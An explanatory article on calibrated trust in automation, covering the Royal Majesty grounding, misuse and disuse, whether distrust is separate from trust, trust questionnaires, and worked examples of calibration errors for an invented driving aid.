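# Calibrated trust in automation: trusting a system for some functions and circumstances and not for others

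## Trust, reliance and automation

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, includes research on trust in automation such as autopilots, alarms and process controllers. Researchers study how much people trust these systems, how that trust compares with what the systems can do, and how it affects decisions to use them, switch them off or check them. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. A person's trust in a system usually varies by function and circumstance. For example, a pilot may correctly trust an autopilot to hold altitude but wrongly mistrust it on a gusty approach.

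### Two failures

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definitions, begins with cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. One is the grounding of a cruise ship. The details come from *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

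The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, steered by an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning and estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch. It stopped correcting for wind and current, and an east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its track. On the evening of 10 June the ship, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See report that the ship drifted for 24 hours, but the NTSB gives more than 34, roughly the whole voyage.

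The officers could have discovered the error in several ways. The GPS receiver showed the letters DR and SOL (for "dead reckoning" and an invalid satellite "solution") on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. A separate radio positioning system, Loran-C, gave the ship's true position at the site of the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the receiver, so the plots always agreed with the automated map and provided no independent check. When an expected buoy failed to appear, the second officer told the master he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He also took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The NTSB concluded that the officers relied too heavily on the automated position display, and it also blamed their training and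 the design of the equipment.

These officers trusted the GPS, but not blindly. They knew that its positions sometimes went bad, but they had learned to recognise this only in episodes they called "chopping", when the radar map moved erratically and an alarm sounded. The alarm went off when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. Once the cable had failed, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The failure gave none of the signs that the officers knew to distrust.

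Paper mills provide the opposite case. Shoshana Zuboff studied three of them, along with several offices and a pharmaceutical company, for a book published in 1988. Pulp operators who had checked the pulp at first hand now watched computer screens instead. A review of the book, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, describes some workers as dependent on a machine they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. Another review, *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, reports that the doubters were unsure what the symbols on the screen meant and what pressing a button did. Some used closed-circuit television to see the floors they used to walk. Operators who could not tell what a symbol referred to had some reason to go and check. Lee and See report that some operators rejected the automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefit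 to the mills, but give no figure for the loss.

### Automation, misuse and disuse

Lee and See define automation as "technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The list follows the four types of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. They proposed this division as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. A designer can automate one type of function heavily and leave another to the operator.

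The bridge of the Royal Majesty automated all four functions. The GPS and Loran-C receivers acquired positions. The navigation system analysed them by drawing the ship on a map and running the comparison that the alarm depended on. The autopilot selected the heading that would keep the ship on its programmed track and moved the rudder to follow it. The fault was in acquiring the position, and the other functions relied on the faulty data. The steering worked throughout the voyage. An officer could not have sensibly said whether "the system" deserved trust that night, because one function had failed while the others were running normally on its output.

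The field's terms for the two kinds of failure come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as the ship's officers did. Disuse is rejecting or neglecting automation that would have helped, as the mill operators did. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

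False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good alarm produces many of them when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that a dangerous condition is present in 100 of every 100,000 checks. An alarm detects 99 of those 100 and sounds wrongly in only 1% of the remaining 99,900. Of its 1,098 alarms, 999 will be false. An operator who responds to each one will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and may well stop responding, even though the alarm misses almost nothing. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

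Misuse and disuse are judgements about reliance, which means letting a system do a task or acting on its output. Lee and See treat reliance as switching the automation on or off, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Real systems have many modes, and people rely on them to varying degrees. The Royal Majesty's officers relied on the GPS for the ship's position and on their own eyes, aided by radar, to spot other ships. They relied very little on the Loran-C.

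### Trust as an attitude

Trust is one explanation of why people rely on a system or refuse to. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter: somebody who loses nothing if a device fails, or who does not depend on it for anything, is not trusting it in this sense. According to Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, almost all studies of automation since 2004 have adopted this definition. (Jieun Lee, of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, is a different person from John Lee, the co-author of the review.)

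Before 2004, researchers disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation about what another party will do. The most widely cited definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others defined trust as the state of vulnerability that a person enters by acting. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour.

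An operator can run a pump by hand or leave it in automatic mode. The operator watches the pump, hears what colleagues say, and comes to believe that automatic mode has held the flow close to its target all week. The operator weighs that belief, partly by feel, and forms an attitude of trust. Because of that trust, the operator intends to leave the pump in automatic mode during the next run. Whether the operator does so depends on the circumstances of the run.

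Trust is the second step in this chain and reliance is the last, and other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. Engaging it may also take more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence, the operator's trust in their own ability to do the job by hand, also affect reliance. If researchers defined trust as a behaviour, they would count the effects of all these factors as effects of trust.

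The same gap makes accidents hard to interpret. The second officer certainly relied on the map display, but it is less clear how much of that reliance was trust. The Loran-C receiver was in the chart room, so checking it meant getting up from the main console, where he could do most of his work seated. The NTSB had testimony that the officers thought the GPS superior to the other instruments, and it noted that the navigation system had been dependable for three and a half years, but it wrote only that the officers "may have believed" a second source unnecessary. Experimenters therefore record trust and reliance separately, usually by asking people to rate their trust and logging how they use the controls. The drawback of treating trust as an attitude is that measuring it depends largely on self-reports.

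### Trusting a machine and trusting a person

The theory of trust in automation began as theory about trust between people, and only part of it applies to machines. People respond to computers socially in many ways, and Lee and See give this as a reason to expect that trust will matter with machines too. But a machine has no intentions. Part of trusting a colleague is believing that the colleague means well and will put one's interests first when it matters, and an autopilot has no such motives to judge. It also does not respond to being trusted. A junior officer who knows that the master is relying on him may take more care, or may resent being checked, but an autopilot steers the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

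The sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished expecting someone to perform a role competently from expecting them to honour a duty to others. When the trusted party is a pump, the second expectation loses its moral meaning and becomes an expectation that the pump will work as intended. In Jieun Lee's study, the question about competence asked how far the pump performed its function properly, and the question about responsibility asked how far it performed the task it was designed to do. Unsurprisingly, the answers correlated at 0.79.

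A machine's designers have intentions, though the machine does not, and a user who trusts the machine is also trusting them. On the Royal Majesty, two companies' designers made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning and assumed that any device using the data would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not program it to read the mark. It assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and that a failed one would send blank or frozen figures. The officers could not have discovered this mismatch from anything on the console.

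### Where the research came from

Lee and See trace the idea to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who argued in 1975, and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust might govern how people deal with automation as it governs how they deal with one another. Sheridan was writing about supervisory control, in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. The supervisor must repeatedly decide when to step in.

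Bonnie Muir turned the suggestion into a theory. In a 1987 paper she adapted Barber's account of trust to machines, and Lee and See cite that paper for the idea of calibrating trust. In 1994 she added a model of how trust grows, taken from research on close relationships between people. She and Neville Moray tested the theory in experiments published as *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Moray also chaired the doctoral committee for John Lee's University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), and Lee and Moray published studies together in 1992 and 1994. Muir's experiments came before Lee's but were published after them. Around 2000 Moray worked with Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh on trust in systems that shift tasks between person and machine. Itoh later supervised Jieun Lee's thesis at Tsukuba.

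A good part of the classic evidence comes from a few people who taught or worked with one another, and much of it from a single simulated factory. Agreement among their studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected laboratories would be. That makes Jieun Lee's thesis valuable, because Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's experiment from scratch and failed to reproduce some of its results.

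### The pasteurisation plant

The factory is a microworld, a simplified simulation of a real system made for experiments. It pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee describes the layout in most detail. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater that warms it with steam. A three-way valve then directs the milk according to its temperature:

- Between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, the milk is pasteurised and goes to the output vat.
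- Below 70 degrees it returns to the main vat for another pass.
- Above 85 degrees it has burned and goes to waste.

The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping the main vat at around 500 litres. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down. The parts depend on one another, because milk that moves faster through the heater needs more heat. In manual mode the operator types in a target rate for the pump. In automatic mode the pump matches the flow of milk into the plant. The operator can change modes at any time. In Jieun Lee's version only the pump has an automatic mode, and the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. Versions of the plant differ in how many parts run automatically, which matters for any experiment on whether trust in one part affects trust in another.

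The plant is useful because the experimenter decides how well each part works. In Jieun Lee's rebuild, the pump might run exactly at its target, always 10% above it, or with a small random error. Independently, the display might show the pump's rate correctly, 10% too high, or with a random error of its own. Combining the three kinds of pump with the three kinds of display gives nine plants. The operators knew that settings might vary because of equipment problems, but not which fault they were facing. After every run, they marked their trust in the pump on a line from "none at all" to "extremely high". The computer logged their score, their manual adjustments and the share of time they left the pump in automatic. The experimenter could therefore compare each person's trust and reliance with the pump's true capability, which no accident investigation allows.

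Vulnerability is part of the definition of trust, and operators of the simulated plant had very little of it compared with the crew on a ship's bridge. In Jieun Lee's first replication, twelve male students trained for at least eight sessions and were paid 2,460 yen a session. The worst they faced was a low score or a simulated shutdown.

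## Justified and unjustified trust and mistrust

The operators in Jieun Lee's experiment rated one pump doing one job, but most working systems do many jobs. In 2013 Robert Hoffman, a psychologist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, wrote with Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink that workers always hold some mix of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in their technology. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues repeated the claim for AI systems in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), adding that in complex workplaces it is "undoubtedly the norm" to trust a system for some tasks while mistrusting it for others.

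They cite earlier research for this but don't say how many users hold such a mixture. "Always" is probably too strong for a simple device that a person has only used in one way. The claim is easier to believe of a ship's bridge or a paper mill, where there are many functions and a worker knows some much better than others.

### Trust in what, and when

Whether an officer's trust in a ship's autopilot is sensible depends on what the officer trusts it to do and in what conditions. For example, the officer might trust the autopilot to hold the programmed track in open water while the satellite signal is good. Trust therefore relates a person, a system, a task and a set of conditions. If the task or the conditions change, the trust may become misplaced even though the officer and the autopilot are the same. Mistrust has the same form. An officer may expect the same autopilot to fail at the same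 task in a narrow channel with a strong cross-current.

A system with ten functions, used in five kinds of conditions, has fifty combinations of function and condition. A user will have good evidence about a few of these and will guess the rest from those few, from what colleagues say, or from a general feeling about the machine. Some guesses will place too much trust in the system and others too little, which is roughly the mixture that Hoffman describes.

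Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, illustrate three of the four possibilities with a chatbot that writes good poems but gives unreliable scientific references. A user who has read many of its poems is justified in trusting it to write another. If the user then accepts a list of references because the poems were good, that trust is unjustified. After finding several false references, the user starts to look up every one, and this mistrust is justified.

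Hoffman and colleagues illustrate unjustified mistrust with a user who trusts an image classifier for good reasons. The classifier then makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user quickly becomes sceptical of everything it produces. Some extra doubt is reasonable, because such a mistake is evidence that the classifier does not work as the user had assumed. The mistrust is unjustified because it extends to kinds of image that the classifier has handled well and to which the mistake is irrelevant.

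### Two meanings of "justified"

In these four cases, the person's attitude fits both the evidence and the system's real performance, or it fits neither. But "justified" can mean either that the person's evidence supports the attitude or that the attitude matches what the system can do, and often only one of these is true.

When the Royal Majesty's GPS lost its satellite signal, years of dependable service still supported the officers' trust in the navigation system, but that trust no longer matched the system's capability. By the following evening, the missing buoy and the lookouts' reports were also evidence against the system, so neither the evidence nor the system's capability justified the trust. The officers' attitude seems to have stayed much the same throughout, so how harshly one judges it depends on which point in the voyage one considers. It also depends on whether one counts evidence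 they could easily have collected from the Loran-C, since people rarely find evidence against one instrument if they never check another.

Mistrust, too, can be both reasonable and mistaken. Suppose a pump's automatic mode runs badly all week and an engineer repairs it overnight without telling anyone. An operator who avoids automatic mode the next morning has good evidence that it runs badly, but is wrong because it has been fixed.

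Conversely, trust can be right by luck. Suppose a driver assumes that a hire car's cruise control will hold its speed on a steep hill, without having tried the model or read anything about it. The cruise control does hold its speed, so nobody notices that the driver would have trusted a worse car just as much. Mistrust can also be right by luck, as when a mill worker who rejects every computer on principle rejects a faulty one.

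How well relying on a system turns out on a given day depends on whether the person's trust matches its capability. Whether evidence supports that trust is a better guide to what will happen when the person moves to another system or conditions change. "Overtrust" and "undertrust" describe only how far trust is above or below capability, so they do not distinguish the officers' trust in the first hour after the failure from their trust in the last hour.

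Researchers who study AI usually mean the match. Alon Jacovi and colleagues, whose term Scharowski and colleagues adopt, call trust "warranted" when it corresponds to the system's trustworthiness. *X-ToM* (2019), which describes a system that explains image recognition to its users, turns the match into two numbers. Suppose that a picture contains ten things and the vision system can detect eight of them. A user believes that it can detect six, and five of those six are among the eight. The user's justified trust is then five eighths. The user also believes that the system will miss the other four, and one of those four is among the two that it really does miss. The user's justified mistrust is one half. (The full measure repeats this for three kinds of inference and averages over many rounds.)

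Justified trust and justified mistrust need separate scores because a user can score high on one by trusting, or mistrusting, the system in everything. A user who believed that the system could detect everything would get a perfect score for justified trust and zero for justified mistrust. Even together, the scores measure only whether the user is right about the system, so a user who guessed correctly would do as well as one who had studied it.

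### Default trust and the forecasters

Hoffman also classifies trust by how people form and hold it. Default trust is unconsidered, as when someone steps into a lift without thinking about the cable. Deliberate trust follows from weighing reasons for and against. A person withdraws contingent trust when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Hoffman uses "negative trusting" as a general term for mistrust, distrust and related states. He treats these as attitudes in their own right, with as many varieties as trust.

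Hoffman and colleagues write that some users accept a computer's output as true because it comes from a computer, while others want reasons. The first group's default trust can be justified. A lift passenger, for example, has a lifetime of uneventful rides as evidence, and could cite it if asked. Default trust is also unavoidable, since nobody can examine every device they depend on in a day. It becomes a problem when someone extends it to conditions outside their past experience.

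Hoffman gives weather forecasters as an example of people who do better. Experienced forecasters look for evidence both for and against the output of their computer models of the atmosphere. Suppose a model shows a storm reaching the coast at noon, but the forecaster has learned that this model tends to move such storms too fast. The forecaster compares the model's pressure map for early that morning with readings from ships and buoys. If the two agree, the forecaster has more reason to accept the noon arrival. If the real storm is lagging behind the simulated one, the forecaster predicts a later arrival but may still use the same model for tomorrow's temperatures.

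A forecaster who works like this knows the model's competence envelope, the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs well. The forecaster's trust is deliberate and conditional, and it includes a good deal of mistrust. Hoffman and colleagues expect people to learn this envelope mainly from tough cases and cases near its edge, so they want users to keep exploring what a system can do instead of settling on a fixed level of trust.

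They also point out that users need to recognise when not to trust a system even though it is working as it should. For example, the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning by design, so an officer who checked only whether it was broken would not have learned whether to trust it.

### Is mistrust only low trust?

Researchers disagree about whether mistrust is simply the bottom of the scale of trust or a separate attitude with its own scale. Most of them write "distrust", which Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, treat as a synonym for mistrust. (Lee and See use "distrust" differently, for trust that falls short of capability.)

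If trust and mistrust lie on one scale, a person with high trust must have low mistrust, whereas two separate scales allow a person to be high on both or low on both. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, trace much of the case for two scales to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He argued that both attitudes simplify an uncertain situation. A person who trusts stops considering the bad outcomes and goes ahead, while a person who mistrusts concentrates on them and takes precautions.

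The management scholar Roy Lewicki and his colleagues added that trust involves feelings such as hope and confidence, while mistrust involves fear and suspicion, and that the absence of hope is not the same as fear. They drew a grid with trust on one axis and mistrust on the other. Someone who is new to a system is low on both, while someone who uses it freely for some purposes and watches it closely for others is high on both.

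Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who favour a single scale for trust and mistrust, replied that there is little to gain from treating the two separately if they are opposites. They also complained that researchers who claimed to measure mistrust had only reversed the wording of questions about trust.

### The most common questionnaire

The dispute matters for results because the questionnaire that researchers use most often contains both kinds of question. To develop it, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, collected words connected with trust and distrust. They asked 120 people to rate how closely 96 of these words were related to trust or to distrust, whether in general, between people, or between people and machines. The higher a word's average rating for trust, the lower its average rating for distrust, with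 correlations of -0.95 and -0.96. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers used the resulting clusters to write seven favourable and five unfavourable statements about a system.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the answers to the five unfavourable statements in their questionnaire and averaged all twelve answers into one trust score. But the correlations behind this conclusion came from ratings of words, not machines, and different people rated the words for trust and for distrust. The result is good evidence that English speakers use "trust" and "distrust" as opposites, but it doesn't show whether one person can both trust and distrust the same system.

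Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008) were the first to try to validate the questionnaire, in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*. They used factor analysis, which finds how many underlying quantities would account for the pattern in people's answers. They found two related but separate quantities, trust and mistrust.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the same question on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two of four videos, one of a system performing well and one of a system performing badly, and filled in the questionnaire after each. Two videos showed a self-driving car that either drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The other two showed a chatbot that answered easy questions either correctly or absurdly, for instance by stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

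A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly. A two-factor model fitted them better, but its score on one measure of misfit was 0.103, above the limit of 0.06 that the researchers had set for a good fit. The trust and mistrust scores correlated at -0.70. Their averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Video | Trust | Mistrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
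| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, apparently not slowing | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The averages look very much as if trust and mistrust were opposite ends of one scale. Wrong answers lowered trust in the chatbot by 2.57 points and raised mistrust by 2.50. For the car, trust fell by 2.04 points and mistrust rose by 2.05. If mistrust were a separate attitude with its own causes, one might expect a dangerous car to raise it by more than it lowered trust.

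Trust and mistrust look less like opposite ends of one scale in individual answers. Much of the -0.70 correlation between them comes from the contrast between good and bad systems. Among people who watched the same kind of system, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the correlation near -0.5. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm also correlated at 0.41 with trust but only -0.17 with mistrust, and these figures would be the same size if the two scores were exact opposites.

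At least two explanations for this do not need a second attitude. The first is the wording. Scharowski and Perrig explain that people who answer carelessly often overlook that a statement is negative, and that people with no strong opinion tend to agree mildly with both a statement and its opposite. Either habit makes the negative statements group together in a factor analysis, whatever they are about. Earlier research found that careless answers from 10% of respondents can be enough to distort the result. A well-known usability questionnaire splits into favourable and unfavourable items in the same way, but its users were advised to keep treating it as one scale because no theory of usability predicted the split. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their result too. They keep the two factors because theories of trust do predict a split, so their reading of the statistics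 relies on the theory at least as much as it supports it.

The second explanation is the content of the unfavourable statements. Of the five, one calls the system deceptive, one calls it underhanded, and one expresses suspicion of its "intent, action, or output". A navigator who mistrusts a GPS receiver whenever the radar map jumps about does not think the receiver is underhanded. One of the favourable statements is about whether the system is dependable. Malice and unreliability are different faults, so questions about them could produce two factors even if expecting a system to fail were the opposite of expecting it to succeed.

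Switching to another questionnaire does not easily solve the problem. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of such questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) report that concepts have proliferated and that validation is very uneven.

### "Healthy distrust"

Peters and Visser think the distinction is useful in practice. Much research on explaining AI systems aims to increase trust, which should help people who reject good advice. Reducing the trust of people who accept bad advice would make them rely on the system less, both when it is right and when it is wrong. They need instead to be able to spot reasons for not relying on a particular answer. Peters and Visser associate that ability with wariness and monitoring, which belong to mistrust, and they argue that users need both enough trust to use a system and a "healthy amount" of distrust.

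Peters and Visser cite psychological experiments in which mistrust had good effects. In some, people in a mistrustful frame of mind remembered more than others, and in one, people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. These experiments did not test people working with AI, and Peters and Visser acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested the two-scale theory and have often appealed to common sense to support it. Their most useful suggestion is that a study measuring only trust could miss the benefit of a tool that helps users find errors. Such a tool might make users more watchful without changing how much they trust the system overall, or might even raise their trust because they can now check for errors.

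The practical argument is sound, but it does not require two scales. Peters and Visser want a user who relies on the right answers and doubts the wrong ones. One can describe that user as having both high trust in the chatbot and high mistrust of it, or as trusting it in some cases and mistrusting it in others.

The usual examples of trust and mistrust existing together pair attitudes toward different tasks. Scharowski and Perrig describe the general case as A trusting B to do one thing and distrusting B to do another. Their AI example is a person who trusts a language model to write an email but not to play chess. In the example of the poems and the references, the person is supposed to be high on both scales. Trust and mistrust seem to coexist in these examples because the question is about "the AI" as a whole. Once we specify the task and the conditions, only one attitude is left for each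 task. A person cannot expect a chatbot both to get a particular reference right and to get it wrong.

This reply works well for mistrust as an expectation of failure, but less well for mistrust as a feeling. Scharowski and Perrig mention smokers who are trying to quit and who both like and dislike cigarettes, and an operator could have mixed feelings about a single function too. The reply also doesn't explain the results from the videos. Each video showed one system doing one kind of task, and the answers still split into two factors. But the questionnaire asked about "the AI" in general, so some people may have been thinking about more than what the video showed. A fairer test would ask about one function in stated conditions, with favourable and unfavourable statements that both concern success and failure.

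Even when a trust question names a specific task, a low rating doesn't show the reason for it. Suppose two pilots both give the lowest possible rating to an autopilot's approach mode in gusty wind. One has never used it in those conditions, and the other has seen it fail three times. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a single trust score cannot distinguish a person who knows nothing about a system from one who has good reason to avoid it. A second scale would distinguish the two pilots, but so would asking each of them how often they had seen the approach mode in use.

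## Calibration, resolution and specificity

Once a trust question names a task and its conditions, researchers can compare the answer with how well the system performs that task. Lee and See use four terms for how well the two fit:

- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.
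- Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole system.
- Temporal specificity is how far trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See illustrate calibration and resolution with a graph of trust against capability. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust.

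Resolution is visible on the graph only with several points. Suppose a factory has five pumps, and their automatic modes hold the right flow from 50% of the time for the worst pump to 95% for the best. One operator's trust in the pumps also runs from 50 to 95, which is good resolution. Another's runs only from 70 to 75, which is poor resolution because a large difference in capability produces a small difference in trust. The slope of a line through the points gives a rough measure of resolution. A slope of 1 means that trust changes as much as capability does, and a slope of 0 means that trust doesn't change. A slope above 1 means that the operator exaggerates the differences.

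An operator can have good resolution and still be poorly calibrated. One who trusts every pump exactly 20 points less than its reliability warrants has perfect resolution but undertrusts all five. Poor resolution still leaves room for some correct judgements. The operator whose trust runs from 70 to 75, for example, will be about right on a pump that works 72% of the time.

The graph does not show which part of a system the person is judging, or when, so Lee and See add functional and temporal specificity. A person with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system, based on its overall capability. A person with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes in capability. Lee and See apply temporal specificity both to a machine that develops a fault and to an unchanged machine whose surroundings change. They say that high specificity makes trust more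 likely to match capability. High specificity doesn't guarantee a match, because a person may judge every function separately and be wrong about each of them.

### A driving aid in clear weather and rain

These ideas are easier to apply with some notation. Let C(f, c, t) be the system's capability at function f, in condition c, at time t, and let T(f, c, t) be a person's trust in it for the same function, condition and time. Both run from 0 to 100. The error is trust minus capability:

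E(f, c, t) = T(f, c, t) - C(f, c, t)

A positive error is overtrust and a negative error is undertrust.

An invented driving aid has two functions, lane keeping and braking. Lane keeping works correctly in 98% of cases in clear weather and 70% in rain, and braking in 95% and 85%. A driver trusts both functions equally in both kinds of weather, expecting each to work correctly in 87% of cases. This example does not yet consider changes over time.

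| Function and condition | Capability | Trust | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, clear | 98 | 87 | -11 |
| Lane keeping, rain | 70 | 87 | +17 |
| Braking, clear | 95 | 87 | -8 |
| Braking, rain | 85 | 87 | +2 |

The driver's trust is wrong in every cell, by an average of 9.5 points if we ignore the signs. For example, the driver overtrusts lane keeping in rain by 17 points and undertrusts it in clear weather by 11. But the four errors add up to zero, so a researcher who asked the driver for one overall figure and compared it with the aid's average capability of 87% would conclude that the driver's trust was perfectly calibrated.

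The zero also depends on giving the four cells equal weight. If the driver moves somewhere drier, where 80% of driving is in clear weather, the aid's average capability rises to 92.7%. The driver's opinion of the aid hasn't changed, but the driver now undertrusts it by 5.7 points on average. The mean absolute error is still 9.5 points, because it happens to be the same in both kinds of weather.

Drivers could do better by making distinctions, though some help more than others. The next table compares four drivers who each know the aid's average capability within the categories they distinguish.

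| What the driver distinguishes | Lane keeping, clear | Lane keeping, rain | Braking, clear | Braking, rain | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 9.5 |
| Function only | 84 | 84 | 90 | 90 | 9.5 |
| Weather only | 96.5 | 77.5 | 96.5 | 77.5 | 4.5 |
| Function and weather | 98 | 70 | 95 | 85 | 0 |

Distinguishing rain from clear weather cuts the mean absolute error by more than half, while distinguishing lane keeping from braking does not reduce it. This aid's capability varies more with the weather than with the function, so a driver who learns only one distinction should learn the one between rain and clear weather. Another machine's capability might vary more with the function.

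The mean squared error is the sum of the square of the average error, which measures general bias, and the variance of the errors, which measures a failure to make distinctions. For the driver who trusts everything at 87%, the average error is zero and the variance is 119.5, so the whole problem is a failure to distinguish. A driver who trusted each function 20 points too little in all weathers would have a squared bias of 400 and no variance. Telling that driver that the aid is better than it seems would solve the problem. Telling the first driver the same thing would reduce the errors in clear weather but increase them in rain.

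Trust that was accurate can also become inaccurate when the system's reliability changes. Suppose the aid's lane keeping is 98% reliable in clear weather on Monday, and a driver trusts it at that level. On Tuesday mud covers the camera, and reliability falls to 80% until someone washes the car. If the driver's trust stays the same, it is 18 points too high, even though the function and the weather haven't changed.

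### What a measurement needs

To assess calibration in an experiment, researchers need measures of trust and capability and a way to compare them. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers that had all three. It excluded studies that showed only that an explanation raised trust, because nobody can judge such a rise without knowing what the system can do. Only two medical papers met the criteria, since many health studies tried to increase trust regardless of the system's capability. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

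Capability is usually easier to determine than trust because experimenters can set it. In most of the papers, they varied the system's reliability directly. In one, it fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%. In another, participants rode in a simulated self-driving car, and snow sometimes obscured its view. Each way of measuring trust leaves out part of the table.

### Questionnaires about the whole system

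The most common instrument is a questionnaire about the system in general. Sixteen of the surveyed papers used the one by Jian and colleagues, and others used a single question of their own. Either gives one trust score for the driving aid, which cannot be broken down into four separate errors.

People's trust in a system may not indicate how much they trust one of its functions. Lee and See report no reliable relationship between people's general trust in others and their trust in a specific person. This finding is only a reason for caution, because a driving aid and its brakes are more closely connected than people in general and a particular colleague.

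Global questionnaires work better for comparisons between systems. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often test calibration by checking whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Passing this test shows that people rank the systems correctly, but not that they trust either by the right amount. People who trusted a 60% reliable system as if it were 85% reliable, and a 90% reliable system as if it were 95% reliable, would pass while overtrusting both. In 49 of the 96 papers, each participant experienced only one experimental condition. When such a study varies reliability, it compares different people, so it can't show whether any one person's trust would change with the system's reliability.

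Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability, or measure how much a person's trust changes when reliability changes. Merritt and colleagues call this change in trust "trust sensitivity" and point out that very sensitive people may be overreacting. In the terms used above, such people may have a slope greater than 1.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared a global questionnaire with ratings of individual cases. They showed 418 people in Britain an AI system's assessments of photographs of skin lesions. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the sets differed in how often the AI was right. After each case, people used three sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also answered 30 questions about their trust in the system before and after the cases.

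The set of cases that participants saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their case-by-case trust but only 0.2% of the variation in their final global trust. Ventura and colleagues fairly conclude that the global scale is less sensitive, but this is not necessarily a fault in the scale. Fifteen cases are a small sample of what a system does, and the researchers had already told participants the system's overall accuracy, so participants might reasonably have changed their opinion of the whole system very little.

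Ventura and colleagues collected a trust rating for each case, but for most of their analyses they averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases. Average trust was not significantly different from the accuracy that people had experienced, but this doesn't show whether people gave higher ratings to the predictions that were right. The driver who trusts everything at 87% would also match on average. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the match may be due to chance.

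### Do trust and capability share a scale?

Subtracting capability from trust makes sense only if both are in the same units. Capability is the percentage of times the system performs correctly. A trust rating is a mark on a line, or a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a person who marks 5 might expect the system to work 95% of the time. If so, a researcher cannot justify saying that the person overtrusts or undertrusts the system by some number of points.

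Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) ran into this problem in *CRiDiT* when they built a chatbot that calculates the gap during use. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each step, software subtracted an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, both between 0 and 1. If the gap exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software counted it as overtrust or undertrust and issued a warning.

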